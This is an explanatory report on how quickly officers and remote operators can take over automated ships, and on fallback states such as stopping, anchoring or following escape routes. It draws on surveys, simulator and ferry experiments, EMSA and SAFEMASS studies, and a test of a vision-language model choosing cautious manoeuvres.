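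| Bridge alarms | No help in 9 cases | Effective in 18 of 37 cases, partly effective in 8, ineffective in 11 |

The captains had less time in the most stressful cases but did not respond noticeably faster. Wróbel and colleagues think that captains hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and find out how urgent the problem is when they get there. In the most stressful cases, the captains had an average of five minutes left to act, though some may have had almost none.

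Collision avoidance was the most common reason for a stressful call, even though captains have plenty of practice at it. According to the survey, this may be because junior officers called too late. An officer may hesitate to disturb the captain, but an automated system could call at a fixed distance or time. Some captains named fire as their most stressful case, although none had mentioned it when asked for the usual reasons for a call. A designer who asks seafarers only about common problems could therefore leave rare but dangerous ones off the list of events that trigger an alert.

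Response times had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007), but everyone in the sample was already qualified as a captain. The result therefore does not show that junior officers would be just as fast, and on an automated ship the person called from bed to take over might be a third officer in their first year.

These numbers are a poor basis for a safety limit. The captains were recalling stressful events, and people are poor at judging how long such events lasted. Only 37 of the 47 answered every question, and Wróbel and colleagues say the sample is hardly representative. They don't report how many captains were asleep when the call came, so the averages may include both captains who were in bed and captains who were at their desks.

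The paper is also inconsistent about whether its figures include the time captains need to walk to the bridge. It says the question covered this time, but later says the answers do not account for it. The description of the question is probably more reliable. If the later statement is right, walking time has to be added to every figure.

These captains found a watch officer on the bridge when they arrived, which is the biggest difference from an unattended bridge. A watch officer can say "the tanker on the left isn't giving way" in three seconds. The captains rated these handovers well above the alarms, which were ineffective in 30% of the most stressful cases. An officer called to an empty bridge would have only the information from the ship's systems, so the survey probably underestimates how long that officer would need to take over.

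More alarms would not necessarily help. In a forum discussion titled *USS J McCain / Alnic MC collision near Singapore*, a seafarer describes a routine generator test in which switching the power sets off every alarm on the bridge. The seafarer warns the watch officer minutes beforehand to ignore the noise and check the steering. The officer still steps towards the loudest alarm, then turns towards the side where more are sounding, then turns again. This is one person's anecdote, but it illustrates the difficulty of responding when one failure sets off dozens of alarms and somebody has to work out that they have a single cause.

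A system built for takeovers could work better than separate alarms. Hochgeschurz and colleagues planned a mobile device that tells the officer why the system is calling and summarises the situation, so the officer can start thinking about it on the way to the bridge. The main display on the bridge would show the traffic on a chart, together with the COLREG rules that apply. Showing how much time is left would also help. Someone would still have to test whether a groggy officer can absorb all this faster than they would absorb a sentence from a colleague.

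### Touching the controls and controlling the ship

Road researchers have measured takeovers far more often than maritime researchers, and they have learned to define carefully when a takeover ends. They usually measure takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving. Some studies count manual driving as starting when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Liang and colleagues count only the first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They cite research showing that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly reflex. Drivers can therefore have their hands on the wheel before they know how to respond.

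A driver's first conscious input may be a bad one. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, separate takeover time from takeover quality, which researchers measure by how close the car came to a collision, how hard it accelerated or how well it followed an ideal path. In their simulator, the timer stopped when the driver pressed a red button on the steering wheel, so a driver could press it within a second and still hit the obstacle. Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of quality. For example, a driver who brakes very hard may stay further from the obstacle, which some studies would rate as a good takeover and others as a poor one.

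At sea, too, an officer who has logged in may not yet understand the situation. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, simulated a sudden handover with students, officers and captains. They hid the display behind a whiteboard until the scenario began, and participants then had to avoid another vessel. Among those who avoided a collision, students and officers acted fairly early to gain time and distance, because they thought they had too little time to understand the situation. Captains acted later, once they had gathered enough information.

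*Characteristics of Actions Taken by Navigators in Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same team, examined what participants did before they manoeuvred. The students observed their surroundings diligently but failed to gather enough information to avoid collisions. Officers who avoided a collision looked at the radar for longer each time, and captains devoted the largest share of their observation to it. A regulator who measured only the time to the first action would rate the captains as the slowest group. But an early change of speed can also be sensible if it gives the officer longer to think. These experiments are the closest available to a takeover on an unattended bridge, but the participants were awake and already at the controls, so they skipped most of the earlier stages.

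Takeover times from road research do not transfer to ships. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average time was 2.72 seconds, with individual studies averaging between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. Drivers are already in their seats, can see the road by looking up and have a vehicle that responds almost immediately. They also need to understand only the next few hundred metres, whereas a ship's officer may have to work out what several ships will do over the next half hour.

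Some patterns in drivers' takeover times probably transfer to ships. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, and the captains' estimates have a similar long tail. Traffic also slows people down. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers with more time available tend to use more of it, which may be why captains report longer times for routine calls than for emergencies. If so, the 6.1 minutes reflects the time captains choose to take more than the time they need.

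Road researchers also recommend allowing more time than the takeover itself requires. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended allowance was six seconds longer. There is no reason to expect the same ratio at sea, but an officer likewise needs extra time to act after understanding the situation.

### From the order to the ship's response

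T_MR does not include the time needed to decide, give the order and carry out the manoeuvre, so designers have to allow for these separately. On a conventional bridge, one person can steer while another calls the engine room or the other ship, but an officer working alone has to do these jobs one after another.

The ship then takes time to respond. A large ship stays close to its old track for a while after the rudder moves, and takes much longer than a car to slow down. The response time depends on the ship's size, speed and load, and the water depth.

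Suppose a system takes one minute to confirm a fault and sound the alarm. The officer needs five minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation, and another minute to decide and give the order. The ship then needs three minutes to get clear. These invented figures add up to 10 minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers three nautical miles. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the two ships must be at least six nautical miles apart when the fault occurs. The officer gives the order six minutes after the alarm, when most people woken from deep sleep would still be groggy.

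## Takeover by a remote operator

An operator ashore who is already watching a screen doesn't have to wake up, climb stairs or let their eyes adjust to a dark bridge. But they see the ship only through its sensors, and the pictures and orders travel over a communications link that can lag or drop out. They may also be looking after several other ships when the alarm sounds.

### Steering through a screen

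In a remote takeover, the operator switches from monitoring the automation while it steers to steering the ship directly. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) calls these remote supervision and remote control. A supervising operator mainly has to decide whether to take control, and may take it needlessly, too late or not at all. Once in control, the operator also has to diagnose the problem and choose a manoeuvre. One analysis in the review identified about 51% more scenarios that could lead to unsafe decisions in remote control than in supervision. This figure counts possible scenarios, so it doesn't mean that operators would make 51% more mistakes.

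An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll more heavily or hear the engine stop. Remote operators lose this "ship sense", so Lynch, in a doctoral thesis on remote control centres, expects them to depend more on technical systems. Ordinary bridge equipment does not restore it. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, an early simulator study, six participants supervised uncrewed cargo ships through a prototype built on a full bridge system. They were still limited in what they could perceive from ashore, even though the researchers assumed the components were reliable.

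The view also affects which manoeuvre an operator chooses. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares describe a bridge simulator test that compared radar alone with radar plus a camera with a narrow field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer. The operator also said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The review cites this test as evidence that delays and poor images change decisions, but the test varied only the view.

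The effect of a delay depends on how close the ship is to danger. If the link takes one second in each direction, the operator sees the ship as it was a second earlier, and the order arrives a second after the operator gives it. In those two seconds a ship at 18 knots travels about 19 metres, which hardly matters on the open sea. A ferry at 3 knots travels about 3 metres, which could be enough to hit the quay. Operators may also oversteer, because they keep turning while they wait for the picture to show a response.

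Porathe doubts that remote operators would keep the skill to steer a ship entirely by hand. He suggests that they give the ship a heading and speed, or drag points on its planned route, and leave the details to the automation. A delay should also cause fewer problems with such orders than with direct steering. He proposes a joystick for emergencies, with a button that suspends automatic control.

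### The ferry experiment

Christensen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 seconds, which comes from an inland vessel experiment that Shyshova and colleagues published in 2024. A Norwegian experiment published the same year shows what can happen when operators have only 20 seconds.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) and *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) report on the same experiment. Its 32 participants, 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games, supervised a simulated version of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

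In the test, the ferry crosses the canal at three knots, detects an approaching boat and stops to let it pass. Stopping puts it in the path of a second boat travelling at about five knots. The automation can't deal with both, so the operator has to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

The researchers varied how long the operator had before the collision and whether a takeover request appeared on the screen. Each participant supervised either one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic. The table gives the share who took control before the collision.

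| Ferries and traffic | Takeover request | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | No | 0% | 100% |

With three ferries and 20 seconds, most operators took over in time when they received the request, and none did without it. But each percentage comes from only a few attempts, because the experiment spread 32 people over eight combinations. The harder condition had more boats as well as more ferries, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty came from supervising three ferries.

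Taking over before the collision is also a lenient measure of success. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and one boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69% with 60 seconds and 20% with 20 seconds. Everyone with 60 seconds pressed the button in time, but nearly a third probably did so when a boat was already too close.

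Operators often did worse at the manoeuvring that followed. In the model, only 12% of manoeuvring after a takeover is rated adequate, 13% is rated a failure, and the rest falls in between. To be rated adequate, operators had to stay clear of both boats and follow a strategy. The researchers interviewed them to establish whether they had followed one. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more did afterwards.

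The experiment probably overstates how well remote operators perform, because participants had to keep watching the screens and the researchers made sure that they could see and hear the takeover requests. It therefore did not test what happens when an operator looks away or misses the alert, two of the more obvious ways for a real takeover to go wrong.

Navigators and gamers did about equally well at controlling a small ferry with a joystick. This is weak evidence that an owner could staff a control room with gamers, because the task gave navigators little opportunity to use what they know about large ships. Konishi and colleagues did find clear differences between students and captains on a simulated ship's bridge.

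Veitch and colleagues also compared five minutes of monitoring with 30, and found that monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Thirty minutes is much shorter than a working shift, though, and operators who have watched uneventful crossings for months may be less attentive than people who know they are in an experiment.

These are early findings, and no larger experiment appears to have replaced them. In 2025, Christensen and colleagues tested a complete handover on the water. Their system raised an alert and began a cautious manoeuvre, and an operator at a shore workstation then took over with a joystick. The equipment worked together, but the test involved one small vessel in a harbour and gives little evidence of how quickly operators in general would respond.

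### Twenty seconds at a console and three minutes to a bridge

The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, compared with figures of around 20 seconds for remote operators. These times are not directly comparable, because the remote figures assume that the person taking over is already in the control room, whereas the captains had to come from wherever they were on the ship.

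The measurements also end at different points. In the ferry experiment, timing stopped when the operator switched to manual control, whereas the captains' estimates include the time to understand the situation. Subtracting 20 seconds from 2.9 minutes therefore doesn't show how long the walk takes.

Cheng and colleagues also started timing at a different point, when the second boat set off, whether or not the operator got an alert. Their measure therefore includes the time to notice the danger, which T_MR leaves out. The 20 seconds was the time they allowed, not the average time operators took. They conclude that operators most likely need more than 20 seconds to regain situational awareness, but their results don't provide a maximum that a designer could use as T_MR.

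A remote operator can also be slow. Porathe describes operators who return to their workstations when an alarm sounds after a long idle period. He expects an operator who has been busy with another ship to need minutes to take over. If a control centre let its night staff sleep nearby, they would again be groggy and have to walk to the console. The owner can claim a short T_MR only for the hours when an operator is at the console and free to respond.

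Better displays could shorten the time an operator needs to understand the situation. Porathe sketches a screen that appears with the alarm and shows the type of danger, the weather and the automation's planned action. A countdown shows how long the operator has before the automation acts, and the operator can accept the plan or choose another with a click. Porathe acknowledges that the screen works only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly.

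### One operator for several ships

Much of the economic case for remote operation depends on one person supervising several ships. MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships that Porathe worked on, envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably only one while a ship was mooring. According to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, the operator under this plan spends about 10 minutes of every hour on each ship.

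Each ship would then go unwatched for 50 minutes of every hour. If the automation detects a problem, the alarm can interrupt the operator at any time. If it doesn't, the problem could go unnoticed for 50 minutes, during which a ship at 18 knots would cover 15 nautical miles. Regular checks by a person are a reasonable defence against problems that trigger no alarm, but they work only if the ship is in no danger between checks.

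When an alarm sounds, the operator has to stop monitoring one ship and work out what is happening on another. The ferry operators with three vessels had to find the one in trouble before they could respond. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares report that current displays are barely adequate for monitoring even one uncrewed ship, so adding five more could overload the operator.

Several ships may also need help at once. A storm, a faulty software update or the loss of satellite positioning could affect a whole fleet. If an operator needed five minutes for each of six ships, the last ship would wait 25 minutes before the operator turned to it. The T_MR for each ship has to include this waiting time, unless the centre has enough spare operators to take the other ships.

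As of late 2025, most remote centres still had one operator per vessel. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions. The student thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* also notes the lack of research on how many vessels one person can monitor. Its experiment compared one, three and six vessels, but had only 13 participants in total. Six ships per operator is therefore a planning assumption, and a regulator should ask an owner to demonstrate it before relying on it.

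### When the link and the automation fail together

A remote operator can take over if the automation fails while the link is working, and the ship can continue unsupervised for a time if only the link fails. If both fail on an uncrewed ship, nobody can take over until someone physically reaches it.

The link to a remote operator may be down during a takeover more often than its overall reliability suggests, because a fire or a loss of power can disable the automation and the radio together. If the link were down 1% of the time and its failures were independent of the automation's, it would be down in about one takeover in 100. If the failures often share a cause, the link might be down in most of the emergencies that require a remote operator, even though it works 99% of the time overall.

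Porathe expects link failures to happen and some requests for help to go unanswered, which leaves the automation in charge whether or not it is ready. Risk studies have paid little attention to this. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review in which only two studies explicitly dealt with communication between the ship and the centre. The paper proposes a database of technical and human hazards that owners could reuse when seeking certification for a ship and its control centre. It also describes a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency that includes operators' response time and workload in its rating of how much protection a remote centre provides.

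*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss-of-control exercise on the *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers along a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator on board. For the exercise, the researchers covered the bridge windows and had the operator work only from the screens, as if ashore. Three firefighters acted as the rescue service and three researchers as passengers.

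The exercise began with a dummy falling overboard. A simulated battery fire followed, and the passengers moved to a rescue boat. Then the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards a nearby object. The operator dropped the anchor remotely and the firefighters towed the ferry away.

The remote anchoring weakens this scenario as a test of a lost link, because the anchor could drop only if at least one command still reached the ferry. If the link had failed completely, the ferry would have needed an anchor that dropped automatically or someone on board to release it. Participants asked for physical controls for such cases, including a pin or lever for the anchor.

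The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat could arrive in about 15 minutes, or up to 45 if the crews were busy elsewhere. A ferry drifting at one knot would cover about 460 metres in 15 minutes and 1.4 kilometres in 45, so in a canal it would almost certainly hit something before the rescue boat arrived.

Once they reached the ferry, the firefighters still had to jump onto a ledge to open the gate and get aboard. They could then have faced controls they had never used, and one said, "We are not mariners to a 100 percent". They suggested that all autonomous ferries have the same simple emergency panel, with a few buttons for the most important actions. The takeover window should include the time rescuers need to work out the controls, as it does for an officer on the bridge.

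The operator found the makeshift control room much calmer than safety drills on board and thought this could make it easier to think clearly. But the operator warned that an emergency on a screen could feel like a video game, and people might not act urgently enough. At the busiest moments, the operator had to keep track of the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and described this as "too many external links". Automatic first messages to passengers would remove some of that work.

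Costa and colleagues tested one ferry with one operator, in good weather, after briefing everyone on the scenarios. They didn't measure takeover times, but they found practical problems that a simulator study could easily miss, such as how a rescuer gets through the gate.

### Reserves on board and ashore

Ships with both a crew on board and operators ashore, such as Japan's MEGURI2040 vessels, need a rule for who takes over. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, found that it was still unclear how control should pass between shore operators, the automation and the crew. They reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships and surveyed captains and researchers. From the review they identified 11 situations in which control might switch, with a suggested person or system to take over in each, and an order of priority among them. This is a useful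 starting point for a ship's procedures, but guidelines and expert opinion can't show that a handover will work under pressure.

The system could call the shore operator first and wake the officer only if necessary. This would spare the officer many false alarms but could lengthen the takeover. If the shore operator had three minutes to deal with a problem before the system called an officer who needs 10, the officer might not be ready until 13 minutes after the first call. Calling both at once would save those three minutes but would wake the officer more often. A sensible compromise is to let the shore operator screen minor alerts and to call both at once when the response deadline is short.

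Having a fast operator ashore doesn't automatically allow a ship to use a shorter T_MR, because T_MR is a maximum and the ship has only its officer when the link is down. If the shore operator needs one minute and the officer needs 10, the owner should compare 10 minutes with T_DL. In waters where T_DL is five minutes, the ship could meet it only while the link was working, so it should have an officer on the bridge or a fallback that starts as soon as the link fails.

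It is less obvious who should have priority once both the officer on board and the remote operator are available. The officer can look out of the window, feel the ship move and steer without the link, which is a good argument for letting the officer overrule the operator. However, an officer who woke up four minutes ago may be much less fit to decide than an operator who has followed the situation from the start, and taking control away from that operator could make things worse. The officer should normally come to the bridge, catch up, and take over only when both agree or when the link fails.

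The person or system steering the ship has to keep steering until the next person has explicitly accepted control, so that there is no gap between them. Porathe also insists that the automation should never disengage and leave the ship to an unprepared operator.

To prevent two people from steering at once, the system should accept orders from only one place at a time and show which one on both the bridge and shore screens. The bridge still needs an emergency override, since the officer may see a danger that the cameras miss. Using it should immediately lock out the shore controls and alert the operator, who might otherwise keep correcting a course that the officer has changed. Christensen and colleagues gave their shore joystick priority over the automation, but a ship with a second joystick on the bridge also needs a rule for when the two people disagree.

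Command also has to be settled when rescuers board an uncrewed ship. In the Stockholm exercise, the remote operator remained captain after the firefighters came aboard, and they followed instructions without taking responsibility for the ferry. They became responsible for each passenger when that passenger boarded the rescue boat. This division is clear as long as the operator can talk to the rescuers and see what is happening. If the link is down, the operator may be unable to do either, so the ship's emergency plan has to specify when command passes to the people on board.

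## What the ship does while it waits

Until someone is ready to take over, the ship has to do something, even if that is carrying on as before. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) gives ten examples of fallback states, from staying at the quay to deliberately beaching the ship. A ship under way has six main options.

### Six ways to wait

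Keeping course and speed needs the least equipment, since an ordinary autopilot can do it with an engine, steering gear and a compass. It may be the best choice on an empty ocean, because the officer will find the ship at its planned position, but it may be the worst if land or another ship is ahead. It can also mislead other crews, because the ship looks normal. The crew of a vessel with right of way will expect the ship to turn, even if the ship's software can no longer detect their vessel.

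Slowing down gives the crew more time to take over before the ship reaches a stationary hazard. A rock three miles ahead is 10 minutes away at 18 knots and 20 minutes away at nine. To slow down safely, the ship needs an engine that responds to commands and enough speed to steer, because a rudder works only when water flows past it. Near moving ships, slowing down can make a collision more likely. Øie and colleagues describe a ship with one vessel closing from starboard, a second on its starboard side on the same course, and a third astern. The second vessel prevents the ship from turning right to give way, and slowing down would bring it closer to the third. Other crews may also take a while to notice, since a gradual loss of speed is hard to see from a distance.

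Any ship with a working engine control can stop, although a large one may travel a mile or more first. To hold position afterwards, a ship needs thrusters that push in several directions, an accurate position fix, a computer to control the thrusters and enough power. Many cargo ships have only one propeller and one rudder, so they would stop and then drift.

*Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (EMSA, 2022), the European Maritime Safety Agency's trial of a risk assessment method, describes a concept for an uncrewed 80-metre container ship that could hold position. If it lost contact with its operators, the ship would stay where it was until the link returned, and warn other ships with lights and AIS. The warnings are important because a ship holding position can look like one that is moving slowly, and other crews may expect it to get out of their way. The ship would have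 two thrusters at the bow and two at the stern, wired so that one at each end would still work if a switchboard failed.

Near a coast, turning towards open water makes sense because it gives the ship the most room for error. To make the turn, the ship needs propulsion, steering, a chart and a correct position, and it should be able to detect traffic. In a busy lane, the turn could take it across the path of the ships behind. Their crews would see a sudden change of course for no obvious reason and have to guess whether another would follow.

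An anchor can keep a ship in place without the engine. The crew or the automation must be able to release it, and the seabed has to hold it. The ship must also be nearly stopped, or the chain may run out and break. Ships usually let out chain several times as long as the water is deep, so they can't anchor in deep water. Other crews are used to seeing anchored ships, but a ship anchored in a channel blocks the way. Anchors may also fail to hold in a storm, as when the *Viking Sky* kept drifting with both anchors down.

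The last option is an escape route that the software plans while everything still works. Two of the examples from Øie and colleagues could work this way: sailing to the next waypoint and stopping there, or "limping home" to a safe place with reduced capabilities. To follow the route, the ship needs propulsion, steering and a correct position, but not the planning software. But a route that was clear 10 minutes ago may now have a fishing boat on it, so the software has to keep updating the route, and the ship still needs some way to detect obstacles. Following the route looks like ordinary sailing to other crews, so it can mislead them just as keeping course and speed can.

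### Stopping at sea and stopping in a channel

Whether stopping is the cautious choice depends on where the ship is. In an invented example, an officer needs 10 minutes to respond and the ship stops as soon as the automation fails. The example ignores the time the ship takes to lose speed.

A ship that stops on the open sea, 20 miles from the nearest land, drifts about 300 metres in a one-knot current before the officer is ready. Another ship 12 miles away, heading straight for it at 18 knots, would take 40 minutes to reach it. Stopping delays the ship by a few minutes and adds very little risk.

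In a narrow channel, the same ship might have 150 metres of deep water on either side. If the current pushes it sideways at one knot, it runs aground in just under five minutes, while the officer is still on the way. A ship following one mile behind at 12 knots would also reach it in five minutes. The following ship would normally steer around it, but a deep-draught ship may not have room.

Now suppose the first ship slows from 12 knots to six and keeps following the channel. The gap closes at six knots instead of 12, so it takes 10 minutes to close, and the rudder still works. This is clearly better than stopping, but it requires propulsion, steering, a correct position and some means of detecting traffic, none of which the stopped ship needed on the open sea.

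A traffic lane in deep water falls between these two cases. A ship that stops there is unlikely to run aground, but the ships behind it expect it to keep moving, and each has to notice that it has stopped and go around it. They probably will in good visibility, but in fog, leaving the lane slowly might be safer than stopping, provided the ship can still detect any traffic it would cross.

The ship also has to start its fallback early enough to complete it. If it will enter the channel in 10 minutes and needs 4 minutes to stop, the automation has to order the stop within 6 minutes. Designers therefore have to subtract the time the fallback takes when they calculate how long the ship can wait for the officer.

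### Why a ship may have no safe state

A driver whose car develops a fault can often pull over and let the brakes hold the car there, but a ship at sea has no equivalent. Rødseth and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to define a fully safe condition for a ship with a stopped engine. The ship is still exposed to wind, waves, current and traffic, and it may drift ashore. The MASS Code, published in IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session*, sets the more realistic standard that being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk.

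Øie and colleagues suggest ranking the fallback states, so that if one fails or the ship cannot enter it, the ship tries the next. The last resort normally has to be a state that the ship can maintain indefinitely. Holding position would not qualify on EMSA's container ship, because its batteries store only enough energy for one return trip plus a reserve. Mooring at a quay would qualify, and anchoring in a sheltered place might. Beaching would probably qualify too, although the hull may then need to be replaced.

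The best fallback also changes along a voyage, so a single instruction to "stop and wait" can be a poor fit. EMSA's container ship crosses the Oslofjord from Horten to Moss, a trip of 5.7 nautical miles that takes about 35 minutes. At the quay in Horten, it can stay moored. In the fjord, the water is up to about 200 metres deep, so anchoring is impractical, and a busy car ferry uses the same route. There the ship could hold position briefly and then make for Bastøybukta, a designated safe harbour where the water is 20 to 40 metres deep and conditions for anchoring are good. Near Moss, it could anchor or continue to the quay.

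The type of emergency matters as well. EMSA also describes a small ferry that carries 12 passengers 1.3 kilometres from central Oslo to a nearby island. The water is at most about 21 metres deep, so the ferry could anchor almost anywhere. Anchoring might be sensible if the ferry lost its link to shore, but with a fire on board it would leave the passengers stuck in the middle of the fjord. EMSA's plan for a fire includes heading for a quay or land, calling for help and dropping the anchor. From the middle of the crossing, the ferry could reach shore in about four minutes at five knots.

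### Letting an AI model choose the manoeuvre

A fixed list of fallbacks works only if the ship can identify which one fits. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, could choose a cautious manoeuvre for the time between an alert and a human taking over. They argue that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can increase risk.

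When an alert arrives, the system takes one picture with a forward-facing camera and identifies the water in it. It then draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and clear of obstacles. It numbers them, with zero for holding position, and sends the picture to the model. The model picks a number and gives a brief reason. The vessel follows that path at one knot until an operator takes over. The system doesn't change the voyage plan, and it doesn't choose again if the situation changes.

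The vessel holds position if the model's output is late or invalid, or if there is no safe path to choose. This is reasonable for a small vessel in a sheltered harbour, but a channel with a current is one of the most dangerous places to stop.

Christensen and colleagues tested the system on 40 harbour scenes that conventional software may misread, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which paths were acceptable and which was best. The researchers compared the models' choices with simple rules, such as always holding position or always taking the path furthest to starboard. GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting performed best overall, using the majority choice from three answers per scene.

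| Method | Choice acceptable to people | Choice among the best | Average change in distance from a fire after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low setting | 68% | 48% | 3.5 metres further away |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | No change |
| Always furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | 2.9 metres closer |

The model beat the simple rules, but people did not accept its choice in about a third of the scenes. The results are also uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the model's 68%, and 35% to 65% for the starboard rule. The distances from the fire come from simulations of ten scenes, in which the model's choices had brought the vessel slightly closer to the fire on average after 10 seconds.

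The models were better at describing a danger than at choosing a path away from it. They nearly always recognised fires but often missed diver flags and people in the water, which were small and easy to mistake for buoys. Sometimes a model sensibly advised slowing down or keeping clear without having recognised the danger. An operator might then wrongly assume that the model had recognised it.

Response time was another problem. GPT-5 on the low setting took about 16 seconds to answer. Some models answered in under 10 seconds, but a modestly smaller share of their choices were acceptable. The handover test on the water, five runs with a diver flag, used a slower setting that took around 30 seconds. A ship at 18 knots would cover about 280 metres in that time, although the experiments assumed that the vessel started from rest. The researchers triggered the alerts by hand, so these runs did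 not test whether the system would notice the flag on its own.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate, but a better model would not remove some other limits. The system can't choose a path outside the camera's view, and the researchers did not test it at night or in rain. A large ship also could not follow a path that began with an immediate turn at one knot. The experiment is good evidence that a model can help choose a fallback, but it does not justify an owner giving a ship's reserve crew longer to respond.

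### What SAFEMASS found

The report by Øie and colleagues is the second part of SAFEMASS, a study for EMSA by DNV GL, a company that certifies ships. They finished it in March 2020, six years before IMO adopted the MASS Code. They imagined three identical uncrewed ships that one bridge operator and one engine operator supervised from shore. Industry experts helped identify hazards in a two-day workshop, and the researchers used 45 of these hazards to build a fault tree of the ways a ship could fail to avoid a collision.

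In the fault tree, avoiding a collision takes four steps: detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Each step depends on the one before, so a ship that fails to detect a kayak will not plan to avoid it. A fifth branch covers the loss of supervision from shore, for example because the link fails or both operators have to leave the room. The danger is that the ship then neither solves the problem itself nor enters a fallback state.

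Øie and colleagues were most concerned about failures that trigger no alarm, because an operator with three ships may not be looking at the right one. Even with an alarm, the operator relies largely on the same sensors as the automation, and may be unable to identify an object for the same reason the software couldn't. Øie and colleagues also thought a failure in the last step would be among the most critical. If the software handles the first three steps and then can't carry out the manoeuvre, other ships may already be close, and the operator has little time left to detect them, understand the situation, make a plan and act.

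They did not expect this type of ship always to judge correctly whether to continue or enter a fallback state, so an operator might have to step in. This is a problem if the ship needs the fallback because no operator is available. They therefore recommend that last-resort fallbacks not depend solely on an operator.

In a fleet, while the bridge operator is steering one ship by hand, the other two are partly or fully unsupervised. Øie and colleagues suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a fallback state, and that the whole fleet should do the same if the control centre loses power. They also propose an emergency stop button for the fleet, and a backup workstation or portable device that could send ships into a fallback state from elsewhere. In their detailed recommendations, which are more tentative than their summary, they ask designers to consider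 the stop button and whether the other ships need a fallback while the operators are busy.

That caution seems right. If one ship were in open water, another in a traffic lane and a third in a narrow channel, stopping all three could create one or two more emergencies. The button should instead trigger the fallback that suits each ship's location. Even then, a false alarm would disrupt all three ships, and the operators would have to return each one to normal operation.

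SAFEMASS does not estimate how likely any of these failures are. Øie and colleagues had no valid data and did not think expert guesses would be reliable. A regulator can use the study as a list of what can go wrong, but not to estimate how often a ship would fail to enter a fallback state.

### When one fault disables both

A fallback is of little use if it depends on the part that has just failed. On EMSA's container ship, one integrated system passes on commands from both the navigation software and the remote operators. EMSA warns that a fault in this system could reduce or remove the ship's propulsion and steering. The ship could then lose its automation, remote control and ability to hold position all at once, even if all four thrusters still worked.

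Duplicate equipment helps with some of these faults. EMSA's design splits the control system into two sides, with one running and the other synchronised and ready to take over. If a component on the first side breaks, the second should keep the ship under control. But if both sides run the same faulty software, the second may fail in the same way.

A false position is harder to deal with, because the ship may not detect that anything is wrong. Suppose someone is sending out fake satellite signals while the ship tries to hold position as its fallback. When the false position shifts, the computer registers the change as drift and uses the thrusters to correct it, so the fallback itself creates the danger by moving the ship away from where it really was.

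The table compares the six options under three faults, assuming the ship has thrusters as well as a rudder but no backup for whatever has failed.

| Option | Total loss of power | Rudder failure | False position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | No | No | Keeps its heading, but possibly towards danger |
| Slow down | Loses speed without control | Yes | Yes |
| Stop and hold position | Stops, then drifts | Yes, with thrusters | No |
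| Turn to open water | No | No | May turn the wrong way |
| Anchor | Only if the release has its own power or works by hand | Yes | Yes, if a depth sounder confirms shallow water |
| Follow a stored escape route | No | No | No |

Øie and colleagues expect a ship in busy waters to have at least two fallbacks available at any time, but two are not enough if a single failure can disable both. For example, a loss of power would prevent the ship from either holding position or sailing to the next waypoint. Holding position and anchoring would be a better pair, as long as the anchor had its own power supply and the water was shallow enough.

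EMSA's stricter definition would catch this, because it counts a safeguard as a separate layer only if neither the original failure nor any other safeguard can interfere with it. In the MASS Code, IMO similarly asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time during normal operation.

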